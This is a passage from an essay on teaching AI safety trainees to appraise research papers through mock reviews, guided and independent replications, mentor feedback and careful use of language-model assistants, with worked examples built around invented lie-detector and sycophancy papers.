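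Long lists of minor faults are harder to discourage because length can look like quality. The ICML newcomers' reviews were about two-thirds longer than ordinary reviewers', and Stelmakh and colleagues warn that the extra length may have influenced the meta-reviewers' ratings. At ICLR, the newcomers' reviews averaged 859 words, compared with 501 for regular reviewers. The longer reviews may well have been good, but a programme that praises thoroughness will probably get longer reviews even if the reviewers' judgement doesn't improve.

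For example, a trainee might list 14 problems with the lie-detector paper, starting with a typo and an unlabelled axis, and mention eleventh that the probe may have detected the instruction. The trainee has found the fatal flaw, but a hurried editor could miss it. CVPR tells reviewers that minor problems the authors can fix shouldn't be the reason for a rejection, so most of the other 13 belong in a separate list at the end.

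A programme can limit the main part of the review to three weaknesses, in order of severity, each with the evidence for it and its effect on the paper's central claim. The trainee can then give the review to a colleague who hasn't read the paper and ask which problem matters most. If the colleague picks a minor problem, the review needs another draft.

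## Replicating papers as reading practice

A reviewer mostly has to trust the authors' account of what they did, but someone who rebuilds the experiment finds out whether that account is complete, because they can't run a method with a missing step. Two Dutch universities have built course projects around replication, and ARENA has turned several finished replications into exercises. Participants probably learn a lot about the paper they replicate, but there is little evidence that they become better at judging other papers.

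### What rebuilding a result reveals

Suppose a trainee replicates the invented lie-detector paper without the authors' code. The authors wrote that they trained their probe on "a middle layer" of the chatbot, so the trainee has to pick one. The trainee also has to decide which word of each answer to take the numbers from, how to word the instruction to lie, and what to do with answers that are partly true. A reader could easily finish the paper without noticing that the authors had made these choices.

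Changing a paper's choices during a replication shows which of them matter. If the probe is right 94% of the time in layer 14 but only 70% in layers 13 and 15, the result is fragile, and the authors may have tried every layer and reported the best. Fragile results are a known problem in machine learning. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) cites studies in which new methods were often no better than old ones after a more thorough search for good settings. In some cases, retraining from different random starting points was enough to remove the advantage.

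Once a replication works, the trainee can easily test whether a claim is broader than the experiment supports, though they have to think of the test themselves. For example, they could replace "answer dishonestly" with "play a quiz contestant who gets everything wrong". If the probe's accuracy then drops to 60%, the probe was detecting the effects of one instruction, and the paper should have limited its claim to that.

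For its 2026 reproducibility challenge, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, asked participants to make changes of this kind, such as strengthening a paper's baselines, removing parts of its method, trying it in new settings, or measuring its success differently. The workshop also warned that probes may pick up clues in the text, and that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A trainee could therefore train the lie-detector probe on a chatbot whose weights have been randomised. If the probe still scored 90%, that score would not come from anything the chatbot had learned about lying.

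### ARENA's guided replication

The designer of an ARENA exercise starts by replicating a paper's main results, using existing code where possible, and writes explanations of anything confusing. They then remove parts of the finished code for participants to fill in, with each gap ideally testing one idea. Places where the designer got stuck often become hints. Each section should end with a satisfying result, such as a plot.

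Dividing a replication into exercises makes a difficult paper manageable, but the exercise designer gets much of the practice in critical reading. For the exercises on *Toy Models of Superposition*, the designer noticed that Anthropic's notebook calculated an important quantity inside a plotting function, and made that calculation a separate exercise. Participants learn how to calculate the quantity but don't practise finding it.

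ARENA's exercise on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of working out who receives something in a sentence, shows what this leaves for the learner. Wang and colleagues explained in 2022 how GPT-2 small, an early language model, does this. ARENA started from a demonstration notebook by TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inside of language models, and then replicated more of the paper directly. The exercise has five main parts:

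1. **Set up the task.** The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Participants measure the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
2. **Find which parts of the model push towards the answer.** This shows an association, but a component can push the right way without being necessary.
3. **Patch activations.** Participants also run a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer becomes "John". They then copy one internal value from the original run into the corrupted run and see how far the preference for "Mary" returns.
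4. **Patch paths.** They repeat this for the route between two particular components.
5. **Rebuild the circuit.** They replicate the paper's results for a minimal set of components that does the task.

A patch's effect is usually reported as

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference. If the original sentence scores 3, the corrupted one −3 and the patched one 1.5, the recovery is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so the patch has restored three-quarters of the gap.

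Participants can look up the results they should get. *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, part of an unofficial guide to ARENA, lists the attention heads (components that move information between words) that should stand out. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 should push strongly towards the right name, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 against it. Someone whose plot looks different knows they have a bug. This saves hours, but it also means they don't have to decide whether an unexpected result comes from a bug, which is one of the hardest judgements in a real replication.

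Participants still have to decide what their plots mean, and it is easy to claim too much. Even the unofficial guide did so in its earlier version, which said that a component is sufficient if patching it restores the behaviour and necessary if patching it breaks the behaviour. The newer version, arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, warns that neither experiment formally proves this, because other components may compensate. GPT-2 small has "backup" heads that partly take over when researchers disable the main ones. A participant who disabled one main head and saw little change could wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

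The logit difference has limits too. It compares only two names, so it can be positive even if the model gives a third word a higher probability. The guide's example uses eight prompts built from four sentence templates. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers usually find circuits using prompts in one narrow format. A model that can do the same task in other formats might use the same components, use them differently, or use other components.

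A participant can test the proposed algorithm with very little extra code. The algorithm finds the names in the sentence, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. If John and Mary go to "Mary Park", both names occur twice and the algorithm has none left to output. But in an informal test with 128 pairs of prompts, GPT-2 small still preferred the right name in 94.5% of the sentences with the extra "Mary", compared with 95.4% of those without. The simple description of the algorithm therefore leaves something out, and finding out what would take more patching.

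Participants following the newer guide write a short report with a conclusion limited to the prompts and components they tested, and one reason why the result might not generalise. This probably requires more critical judgement than the coding does. A facilitator could also have participants propose tests for the whole circuit before they read how Wang and colleagues tested it. Wang's group checked whether the circuit could do the task as well as the full model, included every component involved, and left out irrelevant ones. Their circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest tests, so participants who expect a neat success will learn something from comparing their proposals with the paper.

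Students in a course at Northeastern University start with an observation about a language model and several alternative explanations for it, including that it results from how the model splits up words. For each alternative, they design an experiment that would distinguish it from the main hypothesis, and say what result would convince them. Then they reproduce a published finding with a tool that requires no programming. A programme short of time could add the design step to ARENA's exercise, because it takes only minutes on paper.

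In the last week of ARENA, participants choose a paper and replicate it without a prepared answer. The guided exercises prepare them well for this, since someone who has never patched an activation would spend most of the week on the software. But a programme that copies only the exercises would leave out most of the practice in deciding what to believe.

### The Delft and Amsterdam courses

*ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz, Hung and colleagues, 2020) describes a replication project in a master's course on deep learning at Delft University of Technology. Groups of two to four students spent eight weeks on a paper, with each student working about 13 hours a week. That is about 104 hours per student, or up to 416 per group.

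The University of Amsterdam centred a compulsory master's course, FACT-AI, on a similar project. The course runs full-time for a month, with about 150 students a year. Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency*.

| | ARENA's IOI exercise | Delft | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of paper | Staff choose it | Students choose from staff suggestions or propose their own | Students choose from 10 to 15 papers that staff have checked |
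| Starting point | Partly written code, with hints and solutions | The paper, with or without its code | The paper; groups must extend the method if code already exists |
| How students know they are right | They compare their results with the solutions | They compare their results with the published figures | They compare their results with the published figures and discuss problems with a teaching assistant |
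| Final product | A completed notebook | A blog post, public or private | A report, code and a presentation |

Students in Delft's project can write the method from scratch, run existing code, test how sensitive the method is to its settings, or try new data. They label what they did on a public website. When Yildiz and colleagues wrote, the site had 57 attempts at 24 papers. By the students' own accounts, about 40% had succeeded and about 40% had failed.

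Amsterdam connects the project to critical reading more directly. Before the discussion sessions, students read a well-known paper and write down its main claims and research questions, whether the experiments suit those questions, and whether the evidence supports the answers. They compare answers in small groups, and an instructor then discusses the paper's strengths and weaknesses. A different instructor leads each session to show students that there is no single way to examine a paper, which is sensible because experts often disagree.

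Supervision is intensive. Teaching assistants read the papers before the course starts, and each supervises several groups working on the same paper. In the first year, these groups met their assistant together for an hour twice a week. Halfway through, they submitted a draft report for comments, which Lucic and colleagues say greatly improved the final versions. A safety programme would need to budget for this help, because students mostly needed help with programming.

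Neither course has shown that students become better at appraising papers. Delft's evidence is an anonymous survey answered by 43 students after they added their work to the website. Most said they had learned something new about the scientific process, the answers suggested that they had become more critical of published results, and a great majority valued reproductions more. There was no control group and no test of skill. Yildiz and colleagues call their results "rather preliminary", but in one heading they state without qualification that a reproduction project increases critical thinking. An instructor could ask trainees to find that mismatch as a quick exercise.

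There is some outside evidence that the Amsterdam course produces good reports. In 2021, 30 of its 32 groups submitted their reports to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, encouraged by a 5% boost to their grade. Reviewers accepted nine, nearly 40% of the 23 reports accepted in total. This shows that master's students can produce useful replications in a month with good supervision. But the groups had received a lot of help, and nobody measured how well individual students could appraise a new paper before or after the course.

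One Amsterdam student said they used to accept papers easily but would now be more critical, because many can't be reproduced. That student may have learned to tell good papers from bad ones, or may just trust all papers less, like Ben with his stock complaints. A planted-flaw test that includes clean papers could show which.

Replication takes enough time to make this worth checking. A student could write at least 20 mock reviews, at three to five hours each, in the time that Delft's project takes. Replication is a better use of those hours if a programme also wants to teach research engineering, but a programme that only wants better readers should start with a shorter exercise.

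### The Reproducibility Challenge is no longer mainly for students

Joelle Pineau launched the Reproducibility Challenge at the ICLR conference in 2018. According to Pineau and colleagues, most participants were graduate students doing it as their final course project. They chose from papers that ICLR was still reviewing and could talk to the authors on OpenReview. Participants claimed 123 papers to reproduce.

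The next two rounds moved towards publication. For the NeurIPS 2019 round, participants from 73 institutions claimed 173 accepted papers to replicate, and NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 finished reports. The best appeared in *ReScience*, a journal for replications of computational research. Amsterdam's students entered a later round in the same format.

In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers call the early rounds a very valuable educational exercise, but say they came to want more than a verdict of "reproducible" or "not". They were most interested in reports that tested specific claims in new settings. In 2023 they moved publication to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open reviews, and in 2025 they held a separate conference at Princeton.

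The Challenge became an official track at NeurIPS in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires TMLR to have accepted a paper by 30 September for it to be presented in Sydney in December. The Challenge's committee then checks only whether the paper suits the track. The committee welcomes failures to reproduce a result as well as confirmations, and papers about AI tools that attempt replications.

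This suits researchers who want credit for careful replication, but it is less useful as a course project. A fellow who started at MATS in September 2026 would have had less than a month to finish a replication and get it through a journal's review. Beginners can still submit to TMLR at any time and benefit from the reviews, though the programme will probably be over before the paper reaches a conference. BlackboxNLP's challenge was closer to safety researchers' interests, but submissions closed on 31 July.

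Programmes can easily run the original version. Each group replicates one claim and writes a short report, which another group reviews. The reports from the 2019 round are on OpenReview, so trainees can read good examples before they start. Lucic and colleagues wished they had shown their students more examples. Some groups had written their introductions about the course instead of the paper's topic.

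### Choosing a paper and one claim

Both Dutch courses checked that a project was feasible before students began. Delft required available data, an obvious table or figure to aim for, and reasonable computing needs. Amsterdam required at least one public dataset and experiments that would run on a single GPU. A programme could use the same rules and have someone experienced read the paper first.

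Trainees should then choose one claim, preferably one that would change what they do next. Several groups have already followed up on the main finding of *Emergent Misalignment*, so another replication would mostly be engineering practice. It would be more interesting to test whether a harmless reason for bad behaviour also prevents misalignment with other training data. A trainee could train one copy of a small model to give bad medical advice, and another to give the same advice in conversations where the user asks for wrong answers for a quiz about medical myths. The effect appears even in very small models, so this should take little compute.

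The trainee has to find the original effect first. If neither copy becomes misaligned, the experiment can't show whether the quiz prevented anything.

A trainee can make a rough estimate of the computing budget by hand. Suppose each training run takes 45 minutes on a GPU that costs $2 an hour. Two versions with five random starting points each make ten runs, which take 7.5 hours and cost $15. The trainee will probably have to repeat everything after finding a bug or two, so it is safer to budget for three full rounds, or $45. Testing four learning rates would raise that to $180. Scoring the models' answers costs extra, and a trainee who leaves it out of the budget may run out of money after training the models but before getting a result.

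It also helps to decide in advance how close a result must be to count as a match. The lie-detector authors reported 94% on 200 answers. If the trainee also tests 200 answers, chance alone could easily make the two figures differ by nearly five points:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.94 × 0.06 / 200) ≈ 0.047

A score of 91% would therefore be a reasonable match, while 80% would need an explanation. Without a rule like this, a trainee who admires the authors may well decide that 85% is close enough.

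### When the result doesn't appear

A failed replication has three common explanations: the trainee's code has a bug, the authors left out an important detail, or the claim is false. Beginners tend to favour the last, which is the most exciting.

| Explanation | How to check it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the trainee's code | Test each part on a case with a known answer; run the authors' code and swap in the trainee's version one part at a time | The result disappears when one particular part is swapped in |
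| A missing detail | List every choice the authors didn't specify, vary the most important ones, and ask the authors | The result appears with some reasonable choices but not others |
| A false or exaggerated claim | Have someone else replicate it independently; repeat the run from several starting points | The result stays away after both earlier explanations have been checked |

One useful check on the lie detector is to shuffle the "honest" and "dishonest" labels randomly among the answers. The probe should then be right about half the time on new answers. If it still gets 90%, information about the test answers is leaking into the training.

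A missing detail often becomes a criticism of the paper. If the probe works only when the trainee takes its input from the final full stop of each answer, the paper should have reported this, and readers should expect less from the method in ordinary conversations. The trainee has then learned that the claim is narrower than it looked, even without proving it false.

Asking the authors for help is worth the awkwardness. Pineau and colleagues cite a study in which Raff replicated 63.5% of results from 255 papers. The success rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Pineau's group warns that authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, so the help itself may not explain the whole difference. Still, a trainee who has written to the authors and received no answer can say so in their report.

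A beginner's first failure to replicate a claim isn't strong evidence that the claim is false. Suppose that 20 out of 100 claims are false, and that a beginner fails to replicate 19 of them. The beginner also fails with 40 of the 80 true claims, because of bugs and missing details. Only 19 of the 59 failures, or 32%, then involve a false claim. If careful checking cuts the failures among true claims from 40 to eight, 19 of the remaining 27 failures, or 70%, involve a false claim. The numbers are invented, but they show that most of the value of a failed replication comes from the checks done afterwards.

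Amsterdam's students learned this from their reviewers. One complained that a report didn't explain why some results were so far from the original. Another couldn't tell whether a failure came from a different experimental setup or from mistakes in the code. A programme could require every group with a failed replication to estimate how likely each of the three explanations is and say which check would change those estimates most. Having two groups work on the same paper, as Amsterdam does, provides one of the best checks with little extra work, as long as they don't share code until both have finished.

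Successful replications need checking too. People usually look hard for bugs when their result differs from the paper's and stop when it matches. But two mistakes can cancel out, and running the authors' code reproduces any errors in it. This is one reason Pineau and colleagues see value in implementing a method from its description even when the code is available.

### Coding agents that attempt replications

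Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, can now attempt much of this work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints, organised an effort to reproduce the main claims of every paper at ICML 2026. Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, are also a decent template for human trainees.

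An agent first identifies a paper's major claims and gives each its own page. For every empirical claim, it must run at least one substantial experiment if feasible, and record the exact command, the hardware and how the scale compares with the original. It may run a much smaller experiment only when the real one is unavailable or impractical, and must then label the result "toy" and explain what prevented the full version. A summary table compares the scope, cost and outcome of the reproduction with those of a full replication.

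These rules make it harder to present a small test as a full one, but they don't determine whether the test was fair. Agents may replace a closed model with a similar open one without using the "toy" label, as long as they document the change and the model isn't the paper's research contribution. This may be fine for a paper about a general method, but it could be a serious problem for the lie detector, because a different chatbot might lie differently. Someone has to judge which kind each paper is.

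The guide also doesn't include a search for rival explanations, so an agent following it could reproduce the 94% and miss the problem with the instruction. A trainee who can spot such problems can therefore still contribute, at least to reports that follow this template.

If the agent writes all the code, however, the trainee may never notice the choices the authors left out, because the agent has to fill them in to run the program. A programme can recover some of that practice by making the agent list every such choice. The trainee marks the two that seem most likely to affect the result, predicts the effect of changing them, and has the agent run both versions. With the lie detector, this might take an afternoon, whereas writing the whole experiment by hand could take a week.

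Trainees can also practise on published agent reports. The facilitator removes the summary and gives them the paper, one claim and the record of what the agent ran. They decide whether the experiment tested the claim, whether the result supports it, and what they would run next. If the agent reported a failure, the trainees work through the same three explanations as for their own code, starting with a bug.

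Beginners should probably write at least one small replication themselves before they do this. Mistakes in an agent's experiment are hard to find for someone who hasn't made a few similar mistakes, and exercises with known answers, like ARENA's, let beginners make them without losing much time.

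## Mentor feedback on critiques

Trainees know something is wrong when a replication fails, but they may never find out that a critique is weak, because no result contradicts it. A mentor can point out the mistake the same day. Neither Houry's trial nor the ICML experiment showed that mentoring makes people better reviewers, but Houry's mentors had no training, and a programme can do better by giving its mentors a procedure.

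### Ways to give the feedback

The mentor and trainee can critique the same paper separately and then compare. Each lists up to five flaws in order of severity, gives a verdict on the main claim and estimates how likely that claim is to hold up. The mentor should finish before seeing the trainee's list, because a mentor who has seen it can easily comment on what the trainee wrote and forget what they left out.

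The mentor and trainee can then spend the meeting on their differences. If only the mentor found a flaw, the trainee goes back to the passage that should have revealed it. If they ranked a flaw differently, each explains how it would change the paper's claim if it were real. Sometimes they list the same flaws but reach different verdicts, perhaps because one of them already had strong expectations about the topic.

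Giving feedback on critiques takes a lot of the mentor's time, but it takes less per trainee when several trainees critique the same paper. Suppose the mentor needs an hour to read the paper and write a critique, then 15 minutes with each trainee. One trainee takes 75 minutes, while four take two hours, or half an hour each.

Alternatively, the mentor can read a paper aloud and explain each judgement as they make it. The trainee then hears things that a finished critique leaves out, such as an objection the mentor raised on page two and dropped on page six. The paper should be new to the mentor, since someone who already knows the flaws will seem to find them effortlessly. Explaining aloud may make the mentor read more carefully than usual, but it is probably still a more reliable guide to how they read than asking them, given how badly the mathematicians described their own habits. The mentor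 can pause after each figure so that the trainee can write down a judgement before hearing the mentor's. In winter 2023–24, Nanda's MATS trainees watched him do research live, which applies the same idea to experiments.

When time is short, the trainee can send a list of flaws ranked by how much each threatens the paper's main claim, and the mentor can comment only on the order. A mentor who knows the paper could do this in ten minutes. The trainee won't find out which flaws they missed, but will practise ranking them, which checklists don't teach.

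### A critique with the flaws in the wrong order

Suppose a paper presents a method for training a chatbot to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers show the chatbot 200 false statements, each from a user who claims to believe it. The chatbot agrees with 40% of them before the training and 12% afterwards, and the researchers conclude that their method reduces sycophancy.

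A trainee finds five flaws, all of them real, and ranks them as follows.

| Trainee's rank | Flaw | What the claim becomes | Mentor's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bar chart starts at 10%, so one bar is 15 times as tall as the other | The same claim, with a fairer chart | 5 |
| 2 | The authors tested only one chatbot | The method reduces sycophancy in this chatbot | 3 |
| 3 | The authors give no margin of error | Agreement fell by 28 percentage points, give or take about eight | 4 |
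| 4 | The test statements follow the same template as the training statements | The chatbot disagrees more with false statements worded in this way | 2 |
| 5 | The test includes no true statements | The chatbot may simply disagree with everyone more often | 1 |

The trainee has noticed the fatal flaw but put it last, perhaps because the chart is so easy to prove wrong. "Great list, but think harder about severity" wouldn't help much, because the trainee presumably thought about severity already. More useful feedback would be:

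> All five flaws are real, but I'd put them in a different order. Fixing your first one means redrawing the chart, but agreement would still fall from 40% to 12%, so the conclusion wouldn't have to change. As for your fifth, if the chatbot also disagrees with users who are right, what has the training taught it? Could you rank the list again and tell me what result would convince you that your new first flaw doesn't matter?

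The mentor shows how to check one flaw and leaves the important one to the trainee. The trainee might reply that the authors should also test the chatbot on 200 true statements. If the chatbot agreed with 96% of these before the training and 94% afterwards, the objection would mostly disappear. If agreement fell to 60%, the training would have made the chatbot more contrary, and the authors would have to withdraw or greatly narrow their conclusion.

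The trainee may also have had a reason for putting the chart first. Perhaps other charts in the paper are misleading too, and the trainee no longer trusts the authors. This could be a good argument, so the mentor should ask about the ranking before assuming it was careless.

The mentor can use the next paper to check whether the feedback worked. It might be one about a filter that blocks 98% of dangerous requests but was never tested on harmless ones. A trainee who lists that omission first, without a hint, has probably learned something general. If the trainee misses it, they may have learned only that tests of sycophancy need true statements.

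### What MATS mentors and research managers do

In summer 2026 MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The weekly hour with a mentor is a minimum, and MATS's *Summer 2026* programme description shows how arrangements vary. One mentor uses the hour to go through the fellow's research log. Another adds a two-hour group meeting, and fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, often get two to three hours. Nanda spends an hour and a half a week with each pair of fellows. But in *What I like about MATS and research management*, a MATS research manager says that the default is 30 minutes and that mentor and fellow discuss only the research done so far and the tasks for the next week.

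Research managers are staff who support fellows alongside the mentor, usually in a weekly meeting. In *About my Job*, a London research manager, writing in a personal capacity, reports spending about 30 minutes a week with each fellow. The manager may use this time to "red-team" the fellow's proposals, or look for ways they could fail. The manager also comments on drafts of plans, posts and papers. Pushing back doesn't come naturally to this manager, but they think too much deference fails the fellow, for example by letting them run uninformative experiments. MATS's *Research Manager* job description also mentions feedback on papers, probably meaning those the fellows write.

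Fellows therefore get plenty of criticism of their own work, but none of these descriptions lists critiquing someone else's paper as a set task. The two milestones in MATS's 2026 programme are a proposal or research plan and a poster. Nanda's application task is about 12 hours of original research. Individual mentors may well ask for critiques, but fellows can't count on it.

The nearest thing to a critique is an optional test in which about 394 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes the test and is part of a set of unsigned analyses of MATS's data, published in 2026 on a separate website. The test assesses whether applicants can judge what research is worth doing, which matters to a critical reader, but it doesn't require them to trace a published claim to its evidence.

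MATS could add a critique without creating another assignment by including in each research plan half a page on the paper it builds on most, with the flaws listed from most to least serious. Ten MATS alumni graded the research plans against a rubric in winter 2023–24, so alumni could also comment on the critiques. A research manager could ask how the paper's claim would change if each flaw were real. The London manager says this kind of questioning often doesn't require a deep technical understanding of the project. The mentor would then only have to check whether the most serious flaw is real.

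Fellows that winter were satisfied with their mentorship. They rated it at 8.1 out of 10, and 38% called it the most valuable part of MATS. The average fellow also reported a gain of 1.35 points out of ten in research taste, but this is a self-rating, and people are poor judges of what they have learned. In an opt-in survey of 123 alumni, summarised in *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, respondents gave more credit to connections and a stronger CV than to direct skill development. For the same reason, the survey doesn't show that MATS failed to teach them. The US National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019) recommends using measures of mentoring that have evidence of reliability and validity, and studying mentoring at more than one point in time.

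Mentors' ratings of fellows don't help answer the question either. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, another of the unsigned analyses, covers four cohorts in which mentors rated domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single overall factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation, which implies correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 between the ratings. The analysis calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score, although some fellows may really be good at all four. None of the four ratings is for critical reading, so a high overall rating is only weak evidence of it.

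The halo effect could also affect feedback on critiques. A mentor may read a vague objection generously if it comes from their best programmer. If several trainees have critiqued the same paper, a colleague can remove the names from the critiques before the mentor reads them.

### What research on feedback and mentoring has found

Feedback can make people worse at a task. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from research on feedback. On average, feedback improved performance by a standardised difference of 0.41, but performance declined in more than a third of the results.

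Some of those declines must be due to chance, because each result was based on an average of about 39 observations. If feedback always helped by 0.41, roughly one comparison of that size in ten would still come out negative, which is far fewer than a third. A mentor therefore can't assume that any honest comment will help.

Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it directs attention to the person and away from the task. On this theory, praise such as "you're a natural reviewer" can do harm, just as insults can. The mentor in the sycophancy example avoids both by writing about what would happen to the paper's conclusion. The theory is plausible, but the research, which covered many kinds of task, did not include critiques of machine-learning papers.

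Later work suggests that detailed feedback is more helpful. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 435 studies of feedback in education and found an average standardised difference of 0.48. The average was 0.24 for simple rewards and punishments, and 0.99 for feedback rich in information about the task and how to approach it. The last two averages come from different studies, so other differences between those studies could explain part of the gap. Still, they are a reason for mentors to explain why a flaw matters rather than give a mark out of ten, and the explanation takes only a few more minutes.

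The most senior person may not be the best one to give feedback. *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of PhD Students' Skill Development* (Feldon et al., 2019) followed 336 doctoral students in biology and scored their research skills from samples of their writing. Mentoring by the head of the lab didn't significantly predict how students' skills developed. In labs where postdoctoral researchers took an active part in discussions, students were more than four times as likely to improve steadily. Senior students' engagement also predicted improvement.

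The students weren't randomly assigned to labs, and labs with active postdocs may attract better students or have more money. The study also measured general research skills, and appraisal is only one of them. Still, scored writing is better evidence than satisfaction ratings. The study supports trying an easy experiment in which fellows from an earlier cohort give the first round of feedback on critiques, and the mentor handles only the disagreements. These fellows have less experience than the mentor, but they may remember better what confused them a year ago.

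### Predicting a mentor's judgement without copying it

Nanda suggests that trainees develop research taste by predicting their mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking a question. When the mentor says something unexpected, the trainee should find out what they overlooked, then paraphrase the mentor's argument and ask what is missing. The trainee gets an answer in minutes, whereas it can take months to learn from a project whether an idea was good.

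Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, suggests a similar exercise in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The trainee lists research ideas, the mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the ones they still disagree on after some reflection. Olah describes this feedback as worse than trying the idea but available far more often. A trainee could do the same with the follow-up experiments they propose at the end of a critique.

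When critiquing a paper, the trainee can rank its flaws twice, first by their own judgement and then as they expect the mentor to rank them. If the prediction is wrong, the mentor may know something the trainee doesn't. If the prediction is right but the trainee's own ranking differs, the trainee understands the mentor's view and disagrees with it, so they should look for an experiment that would settle the disagreement. A trainee whose two rankings are always identical may have good judgement, or may just be adopting the mentor's.

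A trainee can become very good at predicting a mentor's critiques without getting any better at judging papers. If the mentor always complains about weak baselines, the trainee only has to list baselines as the first problem with every paper. Mentors also change their minds, as Nanda did about sparse autoencoders, so a trainee who only copies a mentor's opinions will soon be out of date.

Selection can also reward applicants for imitating mentors' judgement. Scores on the MATS taste test were moderately related to whether mentors ranked an applicant. When a ranked applicant was compared with an unranked one, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this measure treats mentors' choices as correct, so a high score for an applicant with sound but unusual judgement would count as an error if mentors hadn't ranked them.

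Olah warns that a researcher's taste depends heavily on their adviser and collaborators, and he has met doctoral students who distorted their interests to suit their adviser. Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers who replied to Olah's exercises, wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be asked for advice. A beginner who ignores a mentor will usually just lose a useful source of corrections.

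Consulting more than one mentor is safer. If one mentor's score is about half shared judgement and half personal opinion, like the 2014 NeurIPS reviewers' scores, the average of two mentors' scores would be about 67% shared judgement, and the average of three about 75%. The mentors have to score the paper separately, because a second mentor who has heard the first one's view adds much less. The grades for MATS research plans also suggest that judges differ. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the unsigned analyses, reports that these grades were only weakly related to mentors' ratings of the same fellows, although the graders and mentors weren't judging quite the same thing.

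Some MATS projects already have co-mentors who could do this. But three mentors who share an office and a research agenda may share a blind spot, and averaging won't remove it. At least one critique should come from somebody who doubts the whole approach. Olah suggests that researchers find a nearby school with different taste, state its view as strongly as they can, and work out why they agree or disagree.

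Mentor and trainee can also bet on something they can check. In the sycophancy example, they might each estimate the chance that the trained chatbot still agrees with at least 90% of true statements. Suppose the mentor says 80% and the trainee says 40%, and the test shows that the chatbot agrees with only 62% of true statements. The trainee's Brier score is 0.16 and the mentor's is 0.64, so the trainee did better this time, since lower scores are better. One bet proves little, but a shared record of 30 or 40 would begin to show on which topics the trainee should defer to the mentor.

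If a paper doesn't allow such a quick test, trainees can keep their critiques and reread them when someone publishes a replication or follow-up. Olah recommends doing the same with research ideas, since other people will eventually try some of them and the trainee can compare the results with what they expected.

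## Language-model assistants for learners

A language-model assistant is a chatbot or similar tool that summarises, explains or criticises a paper on request. It can comment on a trainee's critique within a minute, while a mentor may have only an hour a week for each trainee. Many trainees will use one whatever their programme advises. Experiments with programmers and school pupils suggest that this kind of help often improves people's work more than their skills, and that the results depend a lot on what they ask for.

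### Four uses

A trainee can use an assistant on a paper in four ways, which leave very different amounts of the work to the trainee.

| What the assistant does | What the trainee still practises | What the trainee may stop practising |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the paper | Deciding whether it is worth reading | Finding the central claim and tracing it to the evidence |
| Answers questions during reading | All five component tasks, if the questions are about background | Working out why the authors made a choice |
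| Criticises the trainee's critique | All five tasks in the first draft, then judging the assistant's objections | Noticing their own omissions before someone points them out |
| Writes the critique | At best, checking someone else's objections | Nearly everything |

Summaries suit the many papers that a trainee will only skim. Asking an assistant questions while reading can be risky, because an answer may reveal an objection that the trainee should practise finding. A trainee who asks "What is a linear probe?" about the invented lie-detector paper still has to find its flaws. But if the trainee asks "Why did the authors tell the chatbot to lie?", the answer may mention the main objection, that the probe could be detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

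### What the learning experiments found

Shen and Tamkin's experiment on programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), is especially relevant because it tested whether people could find errors. They gave 52 people, most of them software developers, up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. A random half had a GPT-4o-based chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's main ideas, reading code and finding bugs.

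The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The standardised difference was 0.74, close to what researchers usually call large. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, the part of the quiz most like appraising a paper. The assistant's users finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because its members ran into more errors and had to fix them.

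They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
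| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check or debug their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the ones who asked good questions may already have been better learners. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as people with no assistant, so their habits may have prevented a loss without raising their scores.

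The last row suggests a risk in using an assistant to check critiques. The four people in that row kept asking what was wrong with their code, and they learned the least. A trainee who keeps pasting in a draft critique until the assistant stops objecting would be doing much the same thing.

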